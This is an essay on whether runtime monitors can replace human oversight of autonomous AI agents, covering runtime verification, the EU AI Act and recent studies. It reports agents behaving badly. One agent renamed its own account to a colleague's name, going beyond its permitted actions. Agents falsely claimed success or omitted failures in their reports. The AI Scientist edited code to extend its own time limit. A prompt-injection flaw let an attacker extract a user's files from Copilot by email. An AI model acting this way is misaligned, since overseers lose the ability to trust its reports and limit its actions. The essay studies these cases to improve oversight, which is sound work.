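# Can runtime error detection support human oversight of autonomous agents?

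## Agents, their errors and the monitors that watch them

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act in several steps through tools. It can search files, run commands, send messages or change records, and it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Many organisations that deploy agents add a runtime monitor, which is a program or another model that reads the agent's work in progress and reports suspected errors to a person. The hope is that this error detection can supply human oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, limit, interrupt and correct a system, with the authority and time to do so. Nobody can read every step that a large number of agents take, so it would be convenient if people could wait for an alarm. Whether they can depends on how agents work, what counts as an error, and when anybody checks the work.

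### The agent cycle

The model in an agent only produces text. The *harness*, the software around the model, builds the model's input, carries out its tool calls and applies checks. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a final message or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times for a single user request.

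The cycle stops when the model writes a message instead of a tool request. In Bolin's example, the message reports that the model has added a file. The harness treats that message as the end of the job, and the basic cycle has no step that checks it against the files. The model's only information about the run is the text the harness feeds back to it, so a false statement in that text returns on every later pass until something corrects it. When the text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may omit evidence of a mistake.

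A *run* is one attempt at a task, from the first step to the last, with all its actions and results.

### Fault, error and failure

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) is a benchmark that puts agents to work in a simulated software company, with 175 tasks, an office chat and colleagues played by another language model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one run from the benchmark's released logs. The agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository, then clone the repository (make a local copy) and start a server. It enters the chat as an administrator, opens the user administration page and renames its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sends its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reports that it is still waiting for a reply. The run ends after 22 minutes with nothing cloned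 and the account still renamed.

The benchmark paper has a much shorter account, in which an agent that cannot find the right person on the chat renames "another user". The two accounts disagree about whose name the agent changed. They may describe different attempts at the same task, or the shorter one may be imprecise. Wang and colleagues give counts from the log (201 events, 98 of them agent actions), so their account is safer to rely on. The best model in *TheAgentCompany* completed about 30% of the tasks, and models have improved a great deal since, so the run is useful for seeing how an error spreads but not for estimating how often current agents make one.

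Dependable computing, the engineering of systems that people have to rely on, has separate terms for the stages of such a mishap. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, which implies that identifying the fault takes judgement. Many errors never lead to a failure. For example, an agent may send a malformed command, read the error message and send a corrected command.

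On Wang and colleagues' reading, the fault in the renamed-account run is the agent's decision to rename an account when it could have searched the directory. This leads to two errors. The company's user directory now contains a false name, and after the message fails to reach Alex, the agent's own text contains the false premise that Alex has the question. The failure a user would notice is the missing repository. More failures could follow, because Avižienis and colleagues treat the failure of one system as a fault in any other system that depends on it. For example, anyone who later looked up Alex Turner in that chat could find the wrong account.

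"Correct service" needs a yardstick, and Wang and colleagues supply one by writing the specification of a task as

*S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*),

where *G* is the outcome that must hold at the end, *I* the conditions that must hold throughout, *A* the set of actions the agent may take, and *B* its budget. A run completes the task if *G* holds in its final state. It complies with policy only if, in addition, every single action belongs to *A* and the conditions in *I* hold. A run can also end safely without completing anything, provided that it abstains or asks for help in the way the specification allows. In the renamed-account run *G* required a cloned repository and a running server, and *A* did not include changes to the user directory. The agent missed the outcome, stepped outside its permitted actions and never handed the problem to anyone.

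These failures happened at different times, which affects when a monitor could have prevented them. The repository counted as missing only once the run ended, so an alarm during the long wait could still have saved the task. The unauthorised change was complete as soon as the harness carried out the renaming, so only a check of the request beforehand could have prevented it.

### Where a check can sit

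Wang and colleagues divide a run's operations into eight phases, from authorising the task to auditing it afterwards. Five points are enough for placing checks.

Before the task starts, whoever deploys the agent can set its goal, permissions and budget. The agent could not have renamed anybody without an administrator's login. Before an action takes effect, the harness can hold the proposed tool call and allow it, block it or refer it to a person (a *pre-action check*). A rule against writes to the user directory would have prevented the renaming. After an action, a check can read the result. Wang and colleagues note that two observations in the log contained evidence of what had gone wrong, and nothing in the run responded to either. When the task ends, a test can check the outcome, such as whether the repository is there and the server is running. The benchmark's evaluation scripts score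 each task by checkpoints and give partial credit for incomplete work. Someone can also read the finished record in a later audit, as Wang and colleagues did.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a Partnership on AI report by authors from universities, companies and civil society, argues that no single control catches every problem. It recommends layers of checks before actions, during execution and across steps.

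A runtime monitor does the checking after actions, and it does so again and again while the run continues. The idea is older than language models. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that "reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict", a trace being the sequence of states or actions so far. They call it *online* monitoring if the device follows an execution in progress and *offline* monitoring if it works on a recording, so an audit is offline. (They also use "error" for a human mistake and "fault" for a deviation in the system's behaviour or state, which is worth knowing before reading the two literatures side by side.)

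A monitor that watches a run before it is over should have at least three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. The rule that the agent never changes the user directory starts as inconclusive, since the next step might break it, and becomes permanently false with the renaming. The expectation that Alex eventually replies would become true with a reply, but silence never makes it false, because on turn 81 the reply might still arrive on turn 82. For the monitor to flag the waiting, someone has to replace "eventually" with a deadline, such as ten turns, and the monitor will then sometimes raise an alarm when a colleague is just slow.

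Monitoring also depends on what the monitor can read. In Codex, according to Bolin, the harness receives tool calls and their outputs as plain text, but it receives the model's reasoning as a summary and an encrypted block. A monitor attached to the harness would therefore have a detailed record of the agent's actions but only a summary of its reasoning.

The same detection program can run before or after an agent's tool calls take effect. If the harness waits for the program's result before executing a call, the program works as a pre-action check. If the harness executes the call first, the program can only report errors afterwards. A *monitor-only design* uses the second arrangement. The agent's actions take effect without prior checks, and protection depends on a monitor detecting errors and on someone responding. Most consequences of relying on monitors come from this arrangement, however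 good the detector is.

### Logging, detecting, blocking, correcting

Descriptions of monitoring tend to combine several functions. Partnership on AI, for example, defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour, flags anomalies, and halts execution or escalates to a human. Leucker and Schallhart define runtime verification much more narrowly, as dealing only with the detection of violations. It typically does not change the program's execution, although other mechanisms can build on it. The broader definition is reasonable for describing a product, but the narrower one is better for working out what protects whom, because a deployment can have one of these capabilities without the others.

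Logging keeps a record of what happened. The renamed-account run had a good log of 201 events, but it didn't help anyone at the time. Detecting means judging that something in the record is wrong. Blocking means keeping an action from taking effect. Halting a run does less, because it prevents only the steps still to come. Correcting means putting the state right, which in this run would have taken three repairs: restoring the account's name, sending the question to the real Alex, and removing from the agent's text the premise that Alex already had the question.

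Each of these jobs needs something the previous one does not provide. In his runtime reflection architecture, Leucker places a logging layer before the monitoring layer, and diagnosis and mitigation after it, because detecting a deviation does not usually identify its cause. A program that breaks a communication protocol may, for instance, just be using an old version of it. Avižienis and colleagues likewise divide fault tolerance into error detection and system recovery.

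Wang and colleagues compare families of controls by what each can enforce or restore. Tests and model judges (language models that assess another model's work) can do neither, since they only detect errors. A fixed rule on tool calls can block an action before it takes effect, and a saved checkpoint can restore whatever state it covers. The comparison covers what the controls are built to do, not how well they do it. It does show that adding a better judge to a monitor-only design improves detection but not blocking or correction. Detection without effective correction is also a problem in practice, as no response fully removed the bad state in any of the 95 failed runs that the same researchers studied.

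### Recall, false-alarm rate and precision

Three ratios describe how well a monitor detects failures. As an invented example, suppose a monitor watches 100 runs, 20 of which fail.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound runs | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of failed runs that the monitor flags (15 of 20, or 75%). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound runs that it wrongly flags (8 of 80, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct (15 of 23, or about 65%). A developer can usually raise recall by making the monitor more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms.

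Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. The monitor in the table is right in 87 runs out of 100, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 80. Wang and colleagues make the same point about checking in general. They say we need to measure how often a checker accepts wrong work, because a checker can do this often and still have a good overall score.

Precision differs from the other two ratios in that it depends heavily on how common failures are. If *r* is recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of runs that fail, then

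precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 20%, this gives the 65% precision in the table. If the agent improves until only 2% of its runs fail and the monitor stays the same, precision drops to about 13%, which means roughly seven in eight alarms are false. Precision measured on a benchmark with many failed runs is therefore a poor guide to precision in a deployment where failures are rare.

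The three ratios also depend on whether one counts errors or runs. If an agent sends a malformed command and repairs it one step later, a monitor that flags the command has found a real error, but a tally by run records a false alarm because the run succeeded. None of the ratios measures what happens after the alarm. Avižienis and colleagues use a stricter measure, *coverage*, which is the probability that a fault-tolerance technique is effective, given that an error or fault has occurred. If the monitor in the table flags 75% of failed runs and people fix the problem in half of those, coverage is 37.5%.

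The ratios also don't measure timing. A tally by run counts one failed run caught whether the alarm comes at the renaming or on the last of the 81 turns of waiting.

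## The argument that monitoring can stand in for oversight

A monitor could flag every failed run in time and still leave people without oversight, because oversight also depends on what people understand and have the power to do. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, divides oversight into four components.

*Knowledge* is a realistic understanding of what the agent can and cannot do and how it tends to fail. *Observation* is the ability to see and interpret its work, including the intermediate steps and assumptions. *Control* means directing that work, for example by limiting the agent's tools and data. *Timely intervention* means pausing, redirecting, rolling back or shutting down the agent before errors compound.

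Intervention depends on the other parts of oversight, since a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Builders of the agent products that Passi and Singh observed still concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

A runtime monitor mainly helps people observe an agent. It can check far more of a run than a person can and flag what looks wrong, which also helps people decide when to intervene. It does much less to help them understand the agent's limits, and it gives them no control over the agent beyond what the harness already provides.

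### Three cases from a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. The team runs the agents under fixed conditions and examines the outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching continuously. Even the primer's case about real-time monitoring therefore comes from people studying an analysis, not supervising a live agent. Because the cases come from one laboratory, they can show how oversight goes wrong but not how often this happens.

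The first case concerns auditing after the run. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with an LED on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to compute averages for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used one fly with a lot of labelled data to represent all of them. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group mean, so the answer fell within the benchmark's tolerance and passed. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's procedure. In Wang and colleagues' notation for task specifications, the outcome *G* held, but the agent violated one of the conditions in *I*, that every fly counts.

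Reading the steps could have revealed this error, which no test of the output could have found. But reading them takes a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

In the real-time monitoring example, an agent labels moments of a fly's leg movement as *stance* (the leg is on the ground) or *swing* (the leg is in the air). As a quick check, Ryo, the project's lead researcher, plots the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. Ryo also described an error that is much harder to see. Python counts from zero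 and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for the difference shifts every label by one frame. The code runs without errors and the plot looks plausible, but each label may belong to the wrong moment.

Passi and Singh conclude that monitoring should highlight a few cues that matter to the method instead of displaying everything the agent does. This is sensible, but their example shows how much depends on choosing the right cue. The legs would still alternate after the one-frame shift, so a monitor would need a check aimed at that fault, such as a comparison with hand-labelled frames.

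The last case is about *steering*, the work of configuring and guiding an agent before it starts. The team disagreed about how much of the method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that success would reveal little about the agent. In one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but to Ryo's surprise the maximal prompt used more tokens (the units of text that determine what a run costs). Outside a benchmark a smuggled solution would be fine, but a user who has to spell out every step gains little by delegating the task.

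### Article 14, item by item

Article 14 of the EU AI Act similarly requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while those systems are in use. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains that the providers who develop a system must design it so that people can oversee it, and that Article 26 requires the deployers who use it to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence.

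These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is in force, amended the Act in July 2026. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, reports in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, now apply from 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems that form part of regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Many agents will fall into neither group, so Article 14 is more useful here as a detailed list of what oversight involves than as a rule for every deployment.

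Its fourth paragraph has five items, and item (a) requires overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations and be able to monitor its operation so as to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A runtime monitor can do much of the detecting, but overseers have to gain their understanding from training, documentation and experience with the agent, and addressing an anomaly is a separate task from detecting it. Baum and colleagues add that an agent's unexpected performance may be visible only over a whole run, so a monitor that judges each tool call separately could miss it.

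Item (b) requires overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An alarm can't make them aware of it. Overseers may even come to rely too much on the monitor too, if they take the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong.

Item (c) is the ability to interpret the system's output correctly. A monitor can help by pointing to the step that looks wrong. In the run where an agent renamed an account to "Alex Turner", an alarm that quoted the message and named its actual recipient would have explained most of the problem. But the alarm is also an output that someone has to interpret.

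Item (d) covers the decision not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. If a program scores job applicants, for example, a recruiter can ignore a score. In a monitor-only design, the agent's output is an action that has already taken effect, so the overseer can only try to reverse it. A monitor can prompt the decision, but the authority to make it comes from the organisation, and the means of reversal come from whatever system the agent has changed.

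Finally, item (e) requires that people can intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state. A monitor can trigger a stop faster than a person can, but somebody still has to build the stop and work out which states are safe. For example, if a monitor had halted the Alex Turner run immediately after the renaming, the false name would have stayed in the company's directory.

By this count, a monitor contributes to four of the five items but fully satisfies none. Even some advocates of runtime controls ask for more than a monitor. *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a European Commission discussion forum that promotes an open-source tool, argues that oversight of agents needs evidence for each action. It proposes that the system check each consequential action before the agent takes it and record its decision to permit the action, deny it or send it to a person, with the reason.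 The system should also report how uncertain its risk score is, because a score of 0.4 with an interval of 0.35 to 0.45 justifies a different response from the same score with an interval of 0.15 to 0.85. The post has no official standing, and it acknowledges that the Act prescribes no particular technical design.

### The best case for monitoring

There is a strong practical case for runtime monitors. In its September 2025 report on real-time failure detection, Partnership on AI acknowledges that design and deployment choices influence when agents fail, but treats the period of operation as a critical point for intervention because agents' actions are what directly cause incidents. In the report's framework, how much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, how reversible they are, and its *affordances*, meaning what its architecture enables it to do. An agent that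 summarises documents in a test environment needs little monitoring, while one that can transfer money, remembers earlier sessions and picks its own tools needs a lot. Partnership on AI also finds that failure detection can reduce harm in safety-critical industries.

The speed at which agents work strengthens the case for automated monitoring. Passi and Singh criticize the idea that a person in the loop is enough, and their reasons also support automating the monitoring. Someone who follows an agent live has to work out which information matters, find it and interpret it while the plan changes and the agent keeps acting. If a simple question about presidents' birthplaces produces 7,230 words of messages, a department with hundreds of agents can't review their work by reading it.

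Another reason is that nobody can list every failure in advance. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) make this point in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, responding to people who would rather restrict agents than monitor them. (Srikumar is also the first-listed author of Partnership on AI's report.) They agree that restrictions matter, but argue that "constraints alone assume you can predict failures" and that monitoring is for the failures nobody predicted. One of their examples is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a user's sensitive files by emailing instructions, without the user clicking on anything. They also report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anybody noticed. A good monitor might have caught the exposure much sooner.

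Computing overhead is a weaker objection to monitoring than it used to be. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on what that check flagged. Missing records may be a bigger obstacle. In a separate report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI found that software frameworks for building agents don't consistently generate the records that monitoring needs.

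The argument from unpredictable failures is incomplete, because a restriction can prevent failures that nobody foresaw. An agent without an administrator's login can't rename accounts, whether it is confused, misled by a malicious email or failing in a way nobody has thought of. A monitor meant to catch unforeseen failures also needs some way to recognise them, either as departures from normal behaviour or through another model's general judgement. The unpredictability of failures is a reason to want such a monitor, but it isn't evidence that one works.

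### Control before and after the action

Baum and colleagues approach the problem from philosophy and divide the work differently. Their running example is the leader of a research group whose agent handles her professional correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each reply, the agent saves her almost no time, but if she only checks overall patterns occasionally, she may discover a harm too late to prevent it. They therefore argue that *reactive* oversight, in which a person responds to what the agent does, needs a complement, which they call *anticipatory* oversight.

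Before the agent starts, the group leader writes a *normative agenda*, which sets out the purposes of the delegation, what the agent may do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a matter back to her. The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards, she compares the record with the agenda and revises the agenda for the next round. She therefore exercises most of her control before and after the agent acts, and little while it is acting.

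The idea goes back to research on automation, where the engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's role into planning a task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring the work, intervening and learning from the result. In Baum and colleagues' view, monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up, so supervision of agents has to rely more on planning and teaching beforehand and on learning afterwards.

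Baum and colleagues also describe a failure that individual decisions don't reveal. Over a week, the correspondence agent declines a number of meetings, each for a decent reason, such as that the slot is taken or the topic is marginal. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, so most of the declined meetings are with students. The group leader, who regards mentoring as central to her job, would reject this pattern if she saw it. They call a commitment like hers a *distal* reason, meaning it is remote from any single action, whereas "the slot is taken" is a *proximal* reason. An agent can respond perfectly to proximal reasons and still go against the distal ones.

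The dilemma about the group leader's time applies to a human reviewer, but an automated monitor can read every reply without slowing the agent. It could also keep a running count of declined meetings by type of requester, which would have exposed the pattern by midweek, but only if someone had specified that meetings with students deserve protection. Baum and colleagues allow for such monitors. The mechanisms that enforce the agenda include tripwires, which call a person back under conditions the agenda specifies.

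Their proposal has its own difficulties, several of which they acknowledge. Agendas and inspection schedules can become paperwork that satisfies a regulator without changing anything. Writing and revising an agenda takes sustained attention, which a person without support may not be able to give. Current systems may not follow an agenda reliably or keep records that a person can compare with it, and Baum and colleagues accept that some high-risk deployments should wait in that case. Inspection also comes too late for some errors. If the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, revising the agenda afterward won't undo the disclosure, so preventing irreversible errors depends almost entirely on the boundaries set beforehand.

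### The argument in four premises

The case for relying on monitors has a definite structure once it is spelled out for a monitor-only design. People keep oversight of the agent, the argument goes, because:

1. the monitor recognises the errors that matter;
2. a person can judge its alarms;
3. there is time to act;
4. the error can be corrected.

All four premises must hold for the same error. If nobody can judge an alarm, the response to it is a guess, and a correct judgement doesn't help if the money has already left the account and the recipient won't return it. The premises also depend on different components of oversight. Recognising errors requires observation, much of which can be automated. Judging alarms requires knowledge of the agent and the task. Acting in time and correcting the error require control, including formal authority. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify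 in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or order a new run. Without that authority, a person who receives alarms risks becoming what they call a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures they could not prevent.

A little arithmetic shows how demanding the combination is. Let *q*₁ be the share of serious errors that the monitor flags, *q*₂ the share of those that a person judges correctly, *q*₃ the share of the correctly judged ones that leave time for a response, and *q*₄ the share of the remainder that someone can and does correct. The coverage, or share of serious errors that people catch and put right, is then

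*c* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃ × *q*₄.

If each share is 90%, *c* is about 66%, so roughly one serious error in three gets through. The product also can't be larger than its smallest factor. If people can correct only half of the errors that reach the last stage, *c* stays at or below 50% however good the detector becomes. (These figures are invented. The formula also leaves out the cost of false alarms, which take up the time and attention that *q*₂ and *q*₃ depend on.)

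How often the argument's premises can fail depends on the conclusion drawn from it. The *strong claim* is that monitoring replaces oversight, so an organisation can safely adopt a monitor-only design. This requires all four premises to hold for practically every error with serious consequences. The *weak claim* is that monitoring supports oversight. It requires only that a monitor catches some errors that other controls miss, uses a reasonable amount of resources, and doesn't lead people to neglect those controls.

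Partnership on AI and Srikumar and Nguyen both defend only the weak claim. Partnership on AI treats monitoring as one layer among several, and Srikumar and Nguyen say that sandboxes and limits on capabilities also matter. But an organisation can adopt the strong claim without ever stating it. If it gives an agent broad permissions, removes the approval steps because they slow the work down, and relies on a monitoring dashboard for safety, it is assuming that all four premises hold. For a low-stakes agent whose errors are easy to undo, that may be reasonable.

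### The standard behind the monitor

Even if all four premises hold, the argument is open to doubt, because a monitor compares what an agent does with some standard and can't show that the standard is the right one. The benchmark in the fly laboratory passed the agent's answer because it was within a tolerance. It had no rule that each fly must count separately, because the scientists had not made their ordinary practice part of the test. Baum and colleagues make the general point that reactive oversight can't set the distal reasons by which people should assess a whole run. Those reasons have to be in place before the agent begins.

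A monitor built on a language model doesn't need a complete list of rules, but it still applies a standard. If asked whether anything in the log looks wrong, it might well flag an analysis that uses one fly to stand for the group, which is a real advantage over fixed rules. However, its standard comes from its training and its prompt, and the organisation that relies on its output may never have examined or agreed to that standard. A general sense of good scientific practice might cover the flies, but it wouldn't include one group leader's view of how much time her students deserve.

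The agent also must not be able to change the standard it is checked against. Passi and Singh recount a test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. The researchers had limited how long an experiment could run, and when experiments went over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A monitor that read the limit from the edited code would have found no violation.

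Monitoring can help people discover that their standard is incomplete. Baum and colleagues expect inspection to reveal commitments that the group leader had never written down, and an alarm halfway through the week could prompt that inspection sooner. But somebody still has to decide what the standard should be. The post *Article 14 at runtime* gives the example of an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each action is harmless alone, but in sequence they can amount to theft, so the post argues for inspecting the stream of actions. In the discussion below it, Remy Wehrung replies that the more basic question is why anyone granted the three permissions together. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post, answers that nobody outside the organisation can test its reasons without a record of what the agent did with the permissions, but he agrees that whoever granted them has to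 justify them.

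## Which errors a monitor can recognise

The first premise is that the monitor recognises the errors that matter. A runtime monitor has to judge a run from the part that has already happened. That part is sometimes enough to tell whether the run contains an error and sometimes not, however carefully the monitor analyses it. Computer scientists drew this distinction decades ago for ordinary programs, and it applies to agents too.

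### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, describe a program's execution as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, they treat its final state as repeating forever. A *property* is a set of such sequences, which can be read as the set of acceptable executions.

A *safety property* says that some "bad thing" never happens. If an execution breaks the property, it does so at a definite point, and nothing that follows can repair it. Write σ for an execution, σᵢ for its first *i* states, and σᵢβ for those states followed by a continuation β. Then *P* is a safety property if

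for every σ not in *P*, there is an *i* such that σᵢβ is not in *P* for any continuation β.

A *liveness property* says that some "good thing" eventually happens. No finite stretch of an execution can break it, because the good thing may still be to come. Formally, *P* is a liveness property if

for every finite sequence α, there is a continuation β such that αβ is in *P*.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent finishes with the right files in place" combines "the agent never finishes without the right files in place" (safety) with "the agent finishes" (liveness). If a requirement is stated exactly and the monitor has a full record, the monitor can detect a breach of the safety part as soon as it occurs, but it can't establish a breach of the liveness part while the run continues.

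*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) defines three verdicts for a rule checked during a run. The verdict is false (violated) if no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule, true (satisfied) if every continuation does, and inconclusive (undecided) otherwise.

Suppose an agent must never delete a file without a backup. It backs up file A, deletes A, and then deletes file B, which has no backup. The monitor's verdict is "undecided" after the first two steps and "violated" after the third, and it stays "violated" even if the agent later recovers B. Even in a run with no violation, the monitor cannot report the rule as satisfied while the agent can still delete another file. A narrower rule, that the agent deletes nothing until it has made its first backup, can be permanently satisfied, because no step after that backup can break it.

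*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* shows what such a rule looks like in a form that a monitoring program can check. The 2026 study has five templates for risky actions, including payments and sending data outside. The one for destructive actions is

□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ♦ approved(*a*)),

which means that at all times, every destructive action *a* has an approval of *a* somewhere before it. The templates are deliberately general, and a precise rule may have to tie the approval to one object and a period of time. Otherwise permission to delete one folder on Monday might cover a different folder on Friday.

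A monitor can never conclude that an agent has violated the rule "every request is eventually answered", because the answer could still come, as with the wait for Alex Turner's reply. It can't conclude that the rule is permanently satisfied either, because another request may follow. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore split the undecided verdict in two. The rule is "possibly false" while a request is open and "possibly true" when the agent has answered every request so far. This gives a person a useful list of open requests, but an open request isn't yet an error. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, so the monitor can report an error when the agent misses the deadline.

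Suppose an agent deletes a project folder because it believes the project is over. It has made a backup and obtained approval, so it has broken neither of the rules about deletion. The log could be identical whether or not the project is over. A property accepts or rejects a sequence of states, so it can't distinguish the two cases if the monitor sees only the log. "The plan rests on a false belief" is therefore neither a safety property nor a liveness property of the log. To check for this error, the monitor needs a reference for the truth, such as a register of active projects. "Never delete the folder of a project on the register" is a safety property, and a monitor can check it reliably as long as somebody keeps the register up to date.

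Many of the goals people give agents are incomplete. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a mapping study of 262 papers, describes such goals as partial and dependent on context, and gives "act helpfully" and "escalate appropriately" as examples. Nobody can use these goals to sort an agent's runs into acceptable and unacceptable until someone fills in the details.

### The agent's own report

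When no rule covers an error, a monitor needs other signs of trouble. The easiest to obtain is the agent's own statement at the end of the job. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) measured how reliable that statement is for a capable agent.

Kumar and colleagues ran the agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work in programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. One model, qwen3.7-plus, serves as a gate that checks whether the task is possible, a planner that writes the plan, and an executor that operates the desktop for up to 100 steps. The agent solved 290 tasks completely, and its mean score was 82.9, above the human reference of 72.4. They count the other 71 runs as failures, including those that earned partial credit.

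Of those 71 failures, 64 (90%) ended with a claim of success. Six others ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the last one. The executor had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in roughly 9,100 calls. In 61 of the 64 false claims, it mentioned no obstacle.

The executor often had the relevant information. In one failed run it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then reported that the task was done. This was partly because its instructions reserved the failure tool for unrecoverable errors and told it not to second-guess the gate's judgement that a task was possible. The gate wrongly passed seven impossible tasks, and in four of them the executor reached the correct verdict in its reasoning but then deferred to the gate. The 90% figure therefore applies to this model with this prompt, and different instructions might lower it.

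Kumar and colleagues also tested a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on the same tasks. Only 45% of its success claims were right, compared with 81% for the stronger agent. They report that the weaker agent admitted failure 142 times, and conclude that greater capability had removed the willingness to report trouble. This conclusion is doubtful because most of those admissions probably came when the agent was out of steps anyway. In their data, it claimed success in 214 runs and reached the 100-step limit in 147, which together account for all 361 runs.

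Other agents make fewer false claims. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents write code that controls a robot, then end each attempt with a report and an explicit claim about whether they succeeded. Three configurations built on the newer models Astra and Opus wrongly claimed success in 15%, 34% and 27% of their failed attempts. Asking agents directly whether they succeeded may produce more honest answers, although the models and tasks also differ from those in the OSWorld experiment.

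The rate of false success claims also varies by setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs from eight model families. The agent claimed to have completed an action that it had not in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs. The figure was 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Only the telecom tasks had such a check, so Advani leaves open whether it caused the difference.

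Agents can also mislead by leaving things out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with records of their actions and finds that the reports mention about one action in eleven.

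An agent's report can be false even when the tests behind it passed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent announced "All tasks complete." But its code skipped the step that ensured the indexes for tables that already had a certain kind of key. A monitor that relied on the announcement and the passing tests would have missed the error.

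### From behaviour to an alarm

CURA, the monitor that Kumar and colleagues built, looks for failure in the agent's behaviour. It reads screenshots, actions, reasoning text and measurements such as the duration of each step, all of which the harness already records, and it doesn't call a language model. At each step it computes six signals:

- how often the executor's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles", from a list of sixteen patterns fixed in advance;
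- how unusual the step is for its type of action, judged by its duration, the change on the screen, and the amount of output and reasoning;
- how far the next screen differs from the prediction of a simple model trained on successful runs;
- how many tokens the model produces;
- how the run's visits are spread across different screens;
- how new the current screen is, which counts against risk because a stuck agent stops reaching new screens.

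The phrase signal needs access to the executor's reasoning, so it would be harder to use with a harness like Codex's, which can read only a summary.

CURA puts the six signals on a common scale and adds them up. For signal *j* at step *t*, let *x*ⱼₜ be the measured value, *m*ⱼ its usual value in successful runs and *d*ⱼ its usual spread. The risk score of the step is

*S*ₜ = Σⱼ *e*ⱼ (*x*ⱼₜ − *m*ⱼ) / *d*ⱼ,

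where *e*ⱼ is +1 or −1, so that a higher score always means more risk. A step that looks like an average step of a successful run scores about zero.

One odd step says little about a run, so the monitor accumulates the scores with a method called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which statisticians developed in the 1950s for industrial inspection. The running total starts at *W*₀ = 0 and changes at each step according to

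*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − *k*), with *k* = 0.5.

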